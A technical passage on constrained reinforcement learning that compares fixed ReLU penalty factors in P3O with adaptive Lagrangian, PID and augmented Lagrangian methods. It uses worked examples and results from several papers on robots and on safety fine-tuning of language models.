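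N-P3O was less successful in *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024), which trained a different four-legged robot, Solo-12, under more than 60 constraint terms. CaT cuts off future rewards with a probability that rises with the violation. Policies trained with N-P3O exceeded a torque limit 8% of the time, compared with 0.5% for CaT, and also earned less reward. N-P3O was a baseline in a paper proposing a rival method, and a small κ is only one possible cause of the result. But the result suggests that κ still has to be chosen carefully after normalization.

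### Rules for choosing κ

Most implementations fix κ in advance, and the published values are hard to compare because they multiply different quantities.

| Method | κ | What κ multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 20 | Violation estimate with normalized cost advantages |
| C3PO | 30 | Estimated cost increase beyond a set share of the slack |
| N-P3O, flat ground | 1 | Violation estimate with both parts normalized |
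| N-P3O, rough ground | 0.1 rising to 0.2 | The same |

The C3PO value comes from a benchmark of eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. Copying 20 or 30 into another implementation makes sense only if that implementation scales its rewards, costs and limit term in the same way.

Another option is to start κ low and raise it up to a cap, as P3O's published algorithm does. The cap still has to be above the unknown threshold, so the designer has to guess a number.

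Lee and colleagues raise κ for a different reason. When they enforced the limits fully from the start, the policy settled too early on a poor way of moving. For their rough-ground policy, they set κ to min(0.2, 0.1 × 1.0004^i) at iteration i, so it rises from 0.1 to 0.2 over about 1,730 iterations and then stays fixed. The threshold of 1 for exact normalized advantages, which is above both values, isn't a reliable guide here because with a limit of zero, σ_C shrinks as violations become rare, and the effective factor grows.

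#### Steering rules

Neither schedule uses information about whether the current κ is large enough. Richard Byrd, Jorge Nocedal and Richard Waltz developed "steering" rules that do, in *Steering Exact Penalty Methods for Optimization* (2006). Before choosing a penalty factor, their methods solve an auxiliary problem that ignores the objective to find how far one step could reduce the violation. They then choose the factor by comparing the penalized step with this best case.

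Dolgopolik (2021), in *Steering exact penalty DCA for nonsmooth DC optimisation problems*, writes the rules out as formulas:

1. If some step can meet the approximate limits, raise the factor until the penalized step meets them.
2. If no step can, raise it until the penalized step achieves a fixed fraction of the best possible reduction in violation.
3. If the reduction is large, also make sure that the penalized objective improves by at least a fixed fraction of the factor times that reduction.

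In the disc example, the solution to the auxiliary problem is that a step can lower the cost by at most 1. If the cost must fall by 0.99, the limit is reachable, so the first rule raises κ from 3 to above 6.2. If the cost must fall by 1.01, the limit is unreachable and the second rule applies. With a required fraction of 90%, any κ above about 2.25 satisfies that rule, so κ can stay at 3. A tiny change in the starting policy can therefore double the κ that the rules require.

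The first rule fails at exactly 1, because a step can meet the limit but no finite κ produces that step. Dolgopolik points out that this can happen more generally when the constraints in the subproblem are curved. The revised method requires a fixed fraction of the best possible reduction whenever some reduction is possible, even if a step can meet the limit. In the disc example, κ = 3 would then pass at 0.99, 1 and 1.01.

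Each check may require solving the penalized problem several times with increasingly large factors. According to Dolgopolik, experiments by Byrd and colleagues showed that with this extra work, the methods needed far fewer iterations overall and failed less often. The usual alternative is to multiply the factor by a constant after each iteration until the solution is feasible, but a value that is much too small or too large can slow convergence considerably.

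For P3O, the auxiliary problem would require a second inner loop on the same batch to minimize only the clipped cost estimate. This adds little to the training time when simulation takes up most of it. In Lee and colleagues' flat-ground task, for example, updating the policy took 0.19 seconds per iteration and collecting data took 0.74. But the classical rules assume that the algorithm can evaluate the constraints exactly. With P3O, errors in the cost estimate would affect the result, so an unlucky batch could raise κ unnecessarily.

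A simpler rule uses only the measured violation. In *Exact penalty functions with multidimensional penalty parameter and adaptive penalty updates* (2021), each constraint has its own factor, which increases at every iteration in proportion to that constraint's violation. If the factors stay bounded and the solutions have a limit point, the penalty is exact for the final factors and for any larger ones. This guarantee again relies on exact evaluation. With noisy cost estimates, a policy at a constraint's limit would keep showing small violations by chance, and the factors would keep rising because they never decrease.

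### A limit in every state

A cap on average cost needs only one multiplier. Some tasks call for a limit in every state instead, because an average allows the agent to be reckless in one place if it is careful in others. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, whose first author also led the work on P3O, apply the ReLU penalty to this problem. In each state s that the agent visits, the expected discounted future cost Q_C(s, a) of its action a must be at most δ. The loss is

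E[−Q_R(s, a) + κ·max(0, Q_C(s, a) − δ)],

where Q_R is the expected discounted future reward and the average is over recorded states.

Each state now has its own multiplier λ(s), and a single κ must be at least as large as the largest of them. Suppose each extra unit of speed in some state adds 1 to a car's future reward and k to its future cost. A penalty then slows the car only if κk is greater than 1, so the state's multiplier is 1/k. On an open road with an obstacle far ahead, speed may have a large effect on the risk of a crash, so k might be 0.5 and the multiplier 2. A moment before a likely crash, braking may barely change the outcome, so k might be 0.01 and the multiplier 100.

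When the cost limit applies in every state, one nearly hopeless state is enough to set the threshold for the whole problem, whereas under a limit on average cost the policy can leave that state alone and reduce cost where it is easier. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that λ(s) may tend to infinity in critically dangerous states, and that the largest multiplier is intractable to estimate. They fix κ at 5 for all their tasks because it worked well in practice. In the car example, a κ of 5 is large enough only in states where k is above 0.2.

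They therefore supplement the penalty with a second stage, the Unrolling Safety Layer, which corrects the network's proposed action before the agent acts. If the predicted future cost is over δ, the layer shifts the action in the direction that lowers the cost, up to 20 times. Each shift changes any part of the action by at most 0.05, so 20 shifts can take it from full strength (1) to zero. The correction ignores reward, so κ doesn't have to outweigh it at this stage. The penalty serves to make the proposed action close to the best safe one before it is corrected. The correction still depends on a learned prediction of cost, and in a state where no action meets the limit, it can only reduce the violation.

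A penalty factor that varies from state to state would avoid applying the largest multiplier everywhere. *Exact penalty functions with multidimensional penalty parameter and adaptive penalty updates* does something similar for control problems with a constraint at every moment of a fixed time interval. It makes the factor a function of time, and each iteration raises the factor most when the violations are largest. A robot would need a factor for every state it might visit, so it would have to use another network to learn the factor as a function of state.

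## What happens when the penalty is too small or too large?

In the two-action problem, a κ of 1.9 is only 5% below the threshold of 2, but it has the same effect as removing the limit, because the penalized objective keeps rising until the agent always takes the risk. A κ far above the threshold does not change the optimum, but it can make training worse.

### Below the threshold

The failure is more gradual if each extra unit of cost adds less return than the one before. Suppose the return is 4√p, while the cost is still p and the limit is still 0.25. The slope of the return is 2/√p, which is 4 at the limit, so λ = 4. With κ between 2 and 4, the agent raises p until the slope falls to κ, at p = 4/κ².

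| κ | Best p | Cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 0.25 | at the limit | 2 |
| 3.8 | 0.28 | 11% over | 2.11 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 78% over | 2.67 |
| 2 or less | 1 | 300% over | 4 |

In both problems, the agent goes past the limit as long as the next unit of cost adds more than κ to the return. On a straight segment of the curve of best returns, every unit adds the same amount, so if κ is even slightly too small, the agent goes all the way to the end of the segment. A task with one dominant choice, such as whether to cut through a hazard, has long straight segments. A robot that meets many hazards in different positions has many small trade-offs, some worth more than others, so its curve is closer to smooth. Lee and colleagues' results with plain P3O fit a smoother curve, since violations fell with every increase in κ.

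Neither more training nor starting from a safe policy fixes the violation, because the optimum itself is over the limit. With the curved return and κ = 3, an agent that starts at the limit, p = 0.25, gains 4 in return per unit of p and loses only 3 to the penalty, so training raises p to 0.44.

The violation is at most the extra return divided by κ, because the extra return must be at least as large as the penalty. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly et al., 2025) uses this argument for a method that fine-tunes language models with PPO and a fixed ReLU penalty on average harmfulness. Its theorem guarantees a violation below ε if κ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest absolute reward. If rewards can be both positive and negative, two policies' average rewards can differ by 2R_max, so κ has to be twice as large. The bound doesn't depend on knowing λ, but it allows large violations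 when κ is small. In the two-action problem, the extra return is at most 1.5, so κ = 1.9 guarantees a violation of at most 0.79, and the actual violation is 0.75.

When κ is below the threshold, the training log shows the cost leveling off above the limit while the penalty stays on in nearly every batch. The log may look similar if the limit is lower than any policy can achieve or if the cost estimates are wrong. One way to tell is to continue training from the same point with κ doubled. In the curved example, raising κ from 2 to 4 lowers p from 1 to 0.25. If the cost hardly changes, κ is probably not the problem.

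### Above the threshold

With noisy data, the policy settles where the penalty is active in a fraction λ/κ of batches, as calculated earlier. That fraction also determines how noisy the updates are. The penalty's slope is κ in those batches and zero in the rest, so it has mean λ and variance λ(κ − λ). The table uses λ = 2, a limit of 25 and the earlier standard error of 5.5 for the measured cost.

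| κ | Batches with the penalty on | Where the cost settles | Standard deviation of the penalty's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 25 | 2 |
| 20 | 10% | 18 | 6 |
| 200 | 1% | 12 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 8 | 63 |

The safety margin grows slowly with κ. Raising κ from 20 to 200 adds about one standard deviation to the margin, and each unit of unused cost lowers the return by about 2 units. The noise in the updates grows faster than the margin, roughly as √κ. At κ = 200, the agent takes about 99 small steps toward the limit for every large step away from it.

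This simplified calculation, like the earlier one, assumes small updates and normal noise with the same spread for every policy. It also assumes that the measured cost alone determines whether the penalty is on for a batch, and that each update is proportional to the gradient.

Assuming equal spread probably overstates the margin, because a robot that touches fewer hazards usually has a less variable cost. If the standard error shrank in proportion to the cost, the agent with κ = 20 would settle at 19.5 instead of 18.

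The assumption about step size matters more. P3O's clipping and divergence limit restrict the size of each update, so a tenfold larger κ doesn't produce a tenfold larger update. In the extreme case, every update would change p by the same amount, upward when the penalty is off and downward when it is on. The steps would then balance when the penalty is on in half the batches, and the policy would settle at the constraint limit for any κ above λ. P3O's behavior should lie between this extreme and the assumption behind the table. If its updates usually run until the divergence limit stops them, κ may matter much less than the table suggests.

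#### When one step goes too far

Without such safeguards, a large κ can also stall exploration. Suppose a network outputs p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), gradient ascent on θ uses a step size of 0.1, and p starts at 0.3, slightly over the limit. With κ = 20, one step lowers p to 0.23, and four more steps with the penalty off bring it back to 0.25. With κ = 200, the first step lowers p to 0.007, where the gradient is so small that returning to 0.25 takes about 770 steps. For most of that time the agent hardly ever tries the risky action, so it collects little data on what the action is worth.

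P3O's divergence limit would stop this update near p = 0.24 if each gradient step is small. A large step could overshoot that point because P3O checks the limit after the step. A large κ also loosens the bound on the error from using the old policy's states.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute P3O's weak results in their experiments to poor exploration. They argue that when the penalty is too large, the agent avoids getting close to the constraint limit and misses the high rewards that are often near it. In a navigation task, P3O earned a reward of 0.8, while their own method, FCPO, earned 21.3. They also found that P3O's actions varied much less than FCPO's in a swimming task, which they interpret as excessive caution.

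The reported costs don't fit that explanation very well. P3O's average cost was 43 in the swimming task, against a limit of 25, and 28 in the navigation task. A policy can vary its actions very little and still be unsafe. P3O may have stopped exploring too early in these tasks, but the policies it learned were still unsafe.

### What happened when researchers varied the factor

Zhang and colleagues trained P3O with different values of κ and describe the results as stable "in a wide range of κ". They also varied the cost limit on AntCircle, where a four-legged robot earns reward for moving around a wide circle but must stay inside a narrower safe region. P3O met every limit they tried, and its cost converged close to each one.

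Testing different limits also tests κ indirectly. The best return changes more steeply with the limit when the limit is tight, so λ rises as the limit falls, and a κ that works at the tightest limit has worked in the hardest case tested. The close convergence also resembles what equal-sized steps would produce more than it resembles the wide margins in the table.

Sun and colleagues ran a broader test on FCPO, which combines a ReLU penalty with a multiplier that adapts during training. They tried penalty factors of 5, 10, 20 and 40 on eight tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. Results for four of the tasks are below, with reward first and cost second.

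| Task | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 20.8 / 30.9 | 20.3 / 33.5 | 19.7 / 29.3 | 18.9 / 27.3 |
| CarGoal | 22.4 / 29.5 | 22.8 / 29.3 | 24.0 / 29.9 | 22.2 / 29.7 |
| SafetyAnt | 3146 / 23.0 | 3192 / 23.5 | 3145 / 21.4 | 3146 / 23.0 |
| SafetyHumanoid | 6497 / 23.8 | 6452 / 24.0 | 6496 / 24.1 | 6539 / 25.8 |

The penalty factor made little difference on most tasks. In PointGoal, reward fell by 9% between the smallest and largest factors, and cost also fell, though not at every step. Both Goal tasks stayed over the cost limit throughout. In CarGoal, increasing the factor eightfold left the cost almost unchanged, so the violation is unlikely to have been caused by too small a factor.

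These results provide little evidence about a fixed κ. Sun and colleagues attribute the stability partly to the adapting multiplier, and their update equations support the stronger conclusion that the penalty factor affects training only when the multiplier reaches it. At each iteration, the new multiplier is the old one plus a step proportional to the estimated cost minus the limit, kept between zero and the penalty factor. In P3O, by contrast, κ applies in full whenever the penalty is on.

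#### Where larger factors did harm

Pandit and colleagues tested a penalty much closer to P3O's. With weights between 3 and 10, many of the language model's responses to jailbreak prompts (inputs designed to get around its safety training) remained unsafe. With a weight of 30, all the responses were in the safe region, but the model also gave less helpful answers. Pandit and colleagues attribute this to an overly strict penalty. But 30 may have been the first weight they tested above the threshold, and meeting the limit may itself have required less helpful answers. One would have to test higher weights to distinguish these explanations. If helpfulness kept falling after the limit was already met, the cause would be the penalty.

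Too large a penalty factor can make a policy less safe. *PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a squared penalty to an adaptive multiplier and reports tests at 1, 10, 20, 50 and 100 times the default penalty factor, using a simulated four-legged robot with limits on joint position, speed and torque. The robot met all three limits at up to 20 times the default but violated some of them at higher values. The researchers suggest that the large penalty dominated the policy's gradient, amplified estimation noise and the bias from clipping, and made the corrections oscillate. They kept the setting that damps changes in the multiplier fixed, and say it may need retuning at large factors. A squared penalty grows steeper as the violation grows, so a ReLU penalty could become harmful at a quite different factor.

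In the same experiments, Ding and colleagues found the normalized version of P3O too conservative on two tasks. On the four-legged robot, it earned a reward of 25.7, compared with 27.6 for their best method. It broke the joint-position limit on only 0.17% of samples when 1% was allowed, but it broke the speed limit on 0.11% when 0.1% was allowed. A penalty can apparently be stronger than necessary for one limit and slightly too weak for another. On the other task, with a robot arm, P3O's violation rates were far below those allowed, but it earned only about 1% less reward than the version of PPO-EAL that met both limits.

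Two other tests show the same trade-off with different kinds of penalty. In *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), scaling up the coefficient of a Lagrangian method lowered the cost but slowed the growth of reward. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) varied the weight of a reward penalty for missing a target at the end of an episode. A weight of 100 was too weak for the policy to learn the target, while 1,000 made the gradients so variable that training became unstable. That comparison used a single random seed.

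### Is κ easy or hard to choose?

Zhang and colleagues say the penalty factor κ is easy to tune and insensitive to different settings. Belouadah and colleagues disagree, writing in their CSPO paper that penalty methods need carefully tuned and often large factors to avoid overly conservative policies or persistent constraint violations. They add that large factors can amplify errors and variance in the gradient.

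The mechanisms Belouadah and colleagues describe are real, but their experiments don't test how sensitive P3O is to κ. They ran P3O only at κ = 20, and they used OmniSafe, where the same value can produce a much weaker or stronger penalty than it did for Zhang and colleagues. CSPO also has a setting to choose, the fraction of a violation that each correction aims to remove. They used 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation. They also tested a rule that sets this fraction automatically, which controlled cost about as well but did not consistently improve reward.

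Ding and colleagues write that penalty methods such as P3O often need very large or infinite penalty factors to match the constrained problem. This is true of a squared penalty used alone, but not of P3O's ReLU penalty.

Zhang and colleagues' claim of stability is most believable under their own conditions. They normalized the advantages, which brings the threshold down to about 1 when the estimates are exact, and they capped the size of each update. A κ of 20 then leaves plenty of room for error in both directions. Without normalized cost advantages, as in Lee and colleagues' plain P3O with its κ of 120, the threshold depends on the task's units, and the criticism is much stronger. Even there, reward fell by only 4% as κ rose from 1 to 120.

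A designer who has to guess is therefore usually better off guessing high. A κ slightly below the threshold can remove the limit altogether, whereas multiplying κ by ten adds only about one standard deviation of margin in the noise calculation. But κ can't be arbitrarily high, because the noise in the updates grows with κ, and the results from PPO-EAL suggest that a strong enough penalty can bring the violations back.

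## How does a fixed penalty compare with a multiplier that adapts?

The user of P3O has to choose the price of violation, κ, before training. A Lagrangian method learns its price, λ, along the way. The standard example is PPO-Lagrangian, which runs PPO on reward minus λ times cost and adjusts λ after each batch:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

λ rises while the cost return is over the limit and falls, but never below zero, while it is under. The learning rate η sets the size of each adjustment.

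An adaptive multiplier takes only a few extra lines of code. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a library for safe reinforcement learning, starts λ at 0.001, sets η to 0.035 and gives PPO the advantage (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ). With an episode cost of 50 and a limit of 25, the formula above adds 0.035 × 25 = 0.875 to λ. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the policy's steps from growing as λ grows, without changing which policy is best.

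### The average can be right while the last policy is wrong

In the two-action problem, as with the frozen price β, the best p is 1 when λ is below 2 and 0 when it is above. Suppose each policy update finds the best p, η is 0.1 and λ starts at 1.99:

| Update | λ | Best p | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.99 | 1 | +0.075 |
| 2 | 2.065 | 0 | −0.025 |
| 3 | 2.04 | 0 | −0.025 |
| 4 | 2.015 | 0 | −0.025 |

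λ is then back at 1.99 and the cycle repeats. The agent takes the risk in one update out of four, so the average cost is 0.25 and the average return is 1.5, exactly as at the constrained optimum. But no policy in the run has p = 0.25. The last one either always takes the risk or never does. A smaller η shrinks the changes in λ, but p still jumps between 0 and 1.

One remedy is to save every policy and pick one at random before each episode, which provides the randomization the problem requires. Most practitioners want a single network, though, so they need the last policy to be good, a property called last-iterate convergence. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026), earlier algorithms that guarantee it are either hard to implement or designed for simplified settings.

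### Overshoot and damping

PPO doesn't fully maximize its objective in each update, so p moves gradually instead of jumping, but it can still oscillate. Suppose each round first updates λ with η = 0.4 and then changes p by 0.1 × (2 − λ), starting from p = 0.4 and λ at its correct value of 2. The cost is over the limit, so λ rises until p falls to 0.25. By then λ is about 2.3, so p keeps falling to about 0.10 before λ is low enough for p to rise again. The cycle takes about 31 updates and never dies out.

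In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain these swings with control theory. λ is a running total of past violations, which makes the update an *integral* controller. λ keeps growing until the cost falls back to its limit, so it lags a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. They saw the same lag on a Safety Gym task where a four-legged robot has to press buttons.

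The swings die out on their own if the return and cost curve in the right way. Stooke and colleagues build on an analysis by John Platt and Alan Barr, in which the damping comes from the curvature of the objective plus λ times the curvature of the constraint. In the two-action problem, the return and cost are both linear, so there is no damping.

Their method adds two terms that respond to the cost more quickly:

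λ = max(0, K_P·(J_C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_C − J_C,prev))

I is the running total of J_C − d, kept at or above zero, and J_C,prev is the previous cost return. The K_P term is proportional to the current violation, and the K_D term responds to a rising cost even when the policy is still feasible. This is called PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control. With K_P and K_D set to zero, it reduces to PPO-Lagrangian.

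If we add a proportional term with K_P = 4 to the swinging example and keep K_I at 0.4, the first update raises λ to 2.66 instead of 2.06. The policy reaches the limit in four updates, dips to p = 0.228, and stays within 0.01 of the limit from the seventeenth update on.

On the button-pressing task, Stooke and colleagues found that proportional control damped the swings at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. They also tried a wide range of integral gains K_I on four tasks. When K_I was below 0.1, the proportional term reduced the total violation during training on all four. A large K_I alone also removed the swings, but it lowered return because λ jumped between extremes from one update to the next.

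Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, study the version without the derivative term, PI control. Written as a change from the previous λ, the update is

λ ← λ + K_I·(violation) + K_P·(change in violation),

where a negative violation means the cost is under the limit. If the violation is getting worse, λ rises faster than it would under PPO-Lagrangian. If the violation is shrinking, λ rises more slowly, and it can even fall before the policy is feasible. Ordinary momentum, a common way to speed up gradient methods, has the opposite effect. It raises λ more strongly as the violation improves, which may be why it makes the swings worse.

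Sohrabi and colleagues tested PI control on supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier with each layer limited to 30% density. Plain gradient ascent on the multipliers left the layers between 5 and 28 percentage points under the limit. With PI control, the layers ranged from 1.7 points under the limit to 0.1 over, and test accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.2%. But the proportional term amplifies measurement noise. In an experiment with noisier constraints, PI control was unstable until the researchers averaged the violations over time.

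Reinforcement learning has a lot of such noise, and the benefit of PID control there is less certain. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and a plain Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. On a task where a car must reach goals, both methods earned the same reward. The average cost was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 without it, but the cost in the worst 1% of episodes was at least 83 with PID control and at least 64 without it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID control with a controller that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. Its update rule includes the plain and PID updates as special cases.

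### The multiplier hidden in a ReLU penalty

P3O does not keep a running total of constraint violations. Its penalty is either off or on at full strength, so no lag builds up. Over many updates, however, the penalty acts like a multiplier.

As calculated earlier, training with noisy cost estimates settles where the penalty is on in a fraction λ/κ of the batches. If f is that fraction, then

κ·f ≈ λ.

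With λ = 2, PPO-Lagrangian would apply a constant penalty weight of 2, while P3O with κ = 20 reaches the same average by occasionally applying a weight of 20.

P3O users can use this to roughly estimate λ from a training log. If the cost is steady and a penalty with κ = 20 is active in a tenth of the batches, λ is about 2 and κ is well above the threshold. If the penalty is active in almost every batch, κ is probably close to the threshold or below it. The estimate fails if clipping and early stopping make every step the same size, because the penalty is then active in about half the batches for any sufficient κ.

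The quadratic penalty is also a proportional controller, because its slope is proportional to the violation. It can therefore maintain a steady slope only while a violation remains. Integral control avoids this because λ keeps its value when the violation is zero, which is why Stooke and colleagues keep the integral term.

### Side by side

| | PPO-Lagrangian | P3O |
|---|---|---|
| What the user chooses | Starting λ and η; PID control adds K_P and K_D | κ, or a schedule with a cap |
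| What training learns | The policy, the prediction networks and λ | The policy and the prediction networks |
| Start over the limit | Price builds up from its starting value | Full penalty from the first update |
| Tighter limit | λ climbs to its new value | No delay if κ is large enough; otherwise the violation remains |
| Looser limit | λ has to fall first | Penalty switches off at once |
| Largest possible price | Unbounded unless the user caps it | κ or its cap |

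The two methods can behave very differently when training starts from an infeasible policy. Suppose one update can change p by at most 0.1, and training starts at p = 1 with λ = 0 and η = 0.1. PPO-Lagrangian leaves p at 1 for 26 updates while λ rises toward 2. The policy first becomes feasible at update 34, when λ is 2.27. That is too high, so p keeps falling to 0 and stays there for about ten more updates. With exact data and any κ above 2, a ReLU penalty brings p to 0.25 in eight updates and keeps it there.

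Changing the limit can favor either method. In the earlier problem with return 4√p, the multiplier is 2/√d. At a limit of 0.25 it is 4, so κ = 6 is enough. If the designer tightens the limit to 0.04, the multiplier becomes 10, and P3O with κ = 6 settles at p = 0.11, almost three times the limit. PPO-Lagrangian converges to the new limit, but slowly, because a small excess raises λ only a little in each update. With η = 0.1 and full optimization in each update, it takes about 1,300 updates to bring p down to 0.05. If the designer instead loosens the limit to 0.64, κ = 6 is still enough and P3O can use the extra allowance immediately, while PPO-Lagrangian takes about 75 updates to reach p = 0.6.

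When no policy can meet the limit, an unbounded multiplier λ rises in every update until the reward hardly matters. P3O's penalty coefficient never exceeds κ, so the agent still earns some reward while keeping the violation small.

### Which setting is harder to get right?

Zhang and colleagues argue that Lagrangian methods are hard to use because the results depend on the starting value of the multiplier λ and on its learning rate. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* also warns that the reward may be low if either value is too large, and that the agent may violate the limit if they are too small.

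The argument for an adaptive multiplier is that λ isn't known in advance, so a user can't tell whether a fixed κ is large enough. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2023) make this objection to P3O in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They add that a user can't just choose a huge κ, because the estimation error grows with κ.

Dai and colleagues also tuned several methods on a navigation task with a limit of 50, then reran them at 25 with the same settings. They concluded that P3O may need retuning when the limit changes. In Zhang and colleagues' own test on AntCircle, however, P3O met every limit they tried. The two results are compatible, since κ was probably well above the multiplier at every limit on AntCircle but not on the navigation task.

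Setting the multiplier's learning rate η too low delays feasibility, but setting the fixed penalty κ below the threshold leaves the policy infeasible however long training lasts. A κ above the threshold works from the first update, whereas even a well-chosen η doesn't prevent violations while the multiplier λ is still rising.

Like κ, λ depends on the units of reward and cost. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. This brings the correct multiplier to about 1, much as normalizing advantages does for κ's threshold. With the rescaling, their training curves stayed nearly identical when the reward scale varied by a factor of 100.

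#### A test with 2,480 training runs

The largest of these comparisons is by Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO on eight simulated tasks, four in navigation and four in running under a speed limit. They first fixed λ at 25 values between 0.1 and 10 to trace how return varies with cost. They then picked the best fixed value for each of two cost limits per task and compared it with PPO-Lagrangian and PI control. They ran each setting with ten random seeds.

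No method was consistently best. The table shows how often the average cost exceeded the limit, out of 16 combinations of task and limit, and gives two examples as return / cost.

| Method | Over the limit | PointGoal, limit 10 | PointCircle, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen λ | 7 of 16 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 45.2 / 4.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4 of 16 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 41.8 / 19.9 |
| PI control | 7 of 16 | 22.3 / 27.5 | 46.1 / 23.4 |

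PPO-Lagrangian's average cost never exceeded a limit by more than 11%, even though Spoor and colleagues used a starting λ of 1 and an η of 0.035 throughout. This weakens the complaint that multipliers need careful tuning, at least when the gradients are rescaled, as they were here. But its returns were not always competitive. On one running task with a limit of 400, its return was 2,940, compared with 4,089 for the frozen λ, which also had a lower average cost.

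The frozen λ did badly, as the two-action problem would suggest. Even after 25 trials per task, its cost could land far from the limit, as it did on PointCircle. Spoor and colleagues attribute some of these misses to smoothing in the curves they used to pick the values. These failures aren't evidence against P3O, because the frozen λ penalized all cost, whereas P3O penalizes only the violation.

The PI results probably understate what PI control can do. Spoor and colleagues tested only one configuration, with both gains at 0.0001, whereas Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1. With an integral gain this small, a cost 15 over the limit adds only 0.0015 to λ per update, or about 2.6 over the 1,750 updates of a run. This may be why the cost on PointGoal was 27.5 with a limit of 10 and only slightly higher, 30.8, with a limit of 25.

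Their curves also help in choosing κ. On PointCircle, return rises steeply with cost up to about 20 and then levels off, so a κ that suits a loose limit could be too small for a tight one. On a hopping task, the curve is steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. If the second steep stretch is real, the gain from a large violation could be greater than the slope at the limit suggests, and κ would have to be higher.

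### Keeping the multiplier and adding a quadratic term

The *augmented Lagrangian* combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty. Magnus Hestenes and Michael Powell proposed it independently in 1969, and R. Tyrrell Rockafellar extended it to inequality limits in 1973. For one cost, the objective is

J_R − (1/2ρ)·[ max(0, λ + ρ(J_C − d))² − λ² ].

The penalty's slope is max(0, λ + ρ(J_C − d)), which equals λ when the cost J_C equals its limit d. A quadratic penalty alone has zero slope there. The multiplier provides the missing slope, so the penalty needs neither a kink nor an infinite ρ.

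In the two-action problem, the best p for a given λ is 0.25 + (2 − λ)/ρ, as long as this is between 0 and 1. With ρ = 20 and λ = 0, it is 0.35, the same as for the quadratic penalty alone. The classical method then updates the multiplier with ρ as its learning rate:

λ ← max(0, λ + ρ(J_C − d)).

This adds 20 × 0.1 = 2, so λ is correct after one update and p = 0.25 is now the only maximum. With the curved return 4√p, the same procedure takes a few rounds, and p goes from 0.41 to 0.28 to 0.26.

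Small errors in λ also do less harm, because the best p no longer jumps between extremes. At λ = 1.5, the best p is 0.275, whereas with PPO-Lagrangian's objective it would be 1.

In nonconvex problems, ρ must also exceed a threshold, which depends on curvature. In the earlier example with a bonus for consistent risk-taking, the return was 1 + 2p + 4·violation². With λ = 2, the quadratic term outweighs the bonus only if ρ is above 8. A fixed ReLU penalty needed κ above 5. Both thresholds are finite but unknown in practice. Raising ρ well above its threshold damps the swings further, but eventually makes the problem ill-conditioned, which slows convergence.

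#### How PI control is related

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, prove that the two ways of damping λ, PI control and gradient steps on the augmented Lagrangian, produce exactly the same sequence of parameters for equality constraints when K_P = ρ and the starting values match. For inequality constraints the sequences differ, but under standard conditions both methods converge locally to the same solutions.

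The result requires one gradient step on the parameters for every update of λ, but PPO takes many steps per batch. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien explain that, from the second step on, PI control optimizes the ordinary Lagrangian with λ held constant. They recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in such cases. Its penalty changes with the policy during the update, as P3O's does, while a PI-controlled λ stays constant until the next batch.

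#### APPO

Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization (APPO), Dai and colleagues' version for PPO, puts clipped estimates of reward and cost, much like P3O's, into the augmented Lagrangian and updates λ by the classical rule. (The printed loss subtracts the current policy's excess cost where the derivation adds it, presumably a typo.) Dai and colleagues prove that some finite ρ is enough for the constrained and augmented problems to have the same feasible optimal solutions.

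APPO also adjusts ρ. It multiplies ρ by a constant whenever the cost's distance from the limit exceeds a tolerance of 1/ρ, counting distance on the safe side only up to λ/ρ. The tolerance shrinks as ρ grows, so noisy costs could raise ρ more than necessary. If the measured cost has a standard error of 5.5, as in the earlier example, noise alone will often push the measured distance past the tolerance once ρ is above 0.2. The published algorithm never lowers or caps ρ.

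APPO's average cost was under the limit on all eight test tasks. Among the methods that met the limit, it had the highest return on six tasks, tied on one, and was within one point of PID control on the other. P3O also met all eight limits but had lower returns. Costs varied a lot around these averages. On one navigation task with a limit of 25, APPO's average cost was 24.3, with a 95% interval of ±19.7. When Dai and colleagues removed the multiplier and kept only the quadratic penalty, cost control got worse.

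#### PPO-EAL

PPO-EAL, the method whose penalty factor Ding and colleagues varied in the previous section, uses a slightly different objective:

J_R − λ(J_C − d) − (ρ/2)·max(0, J_C − d)².

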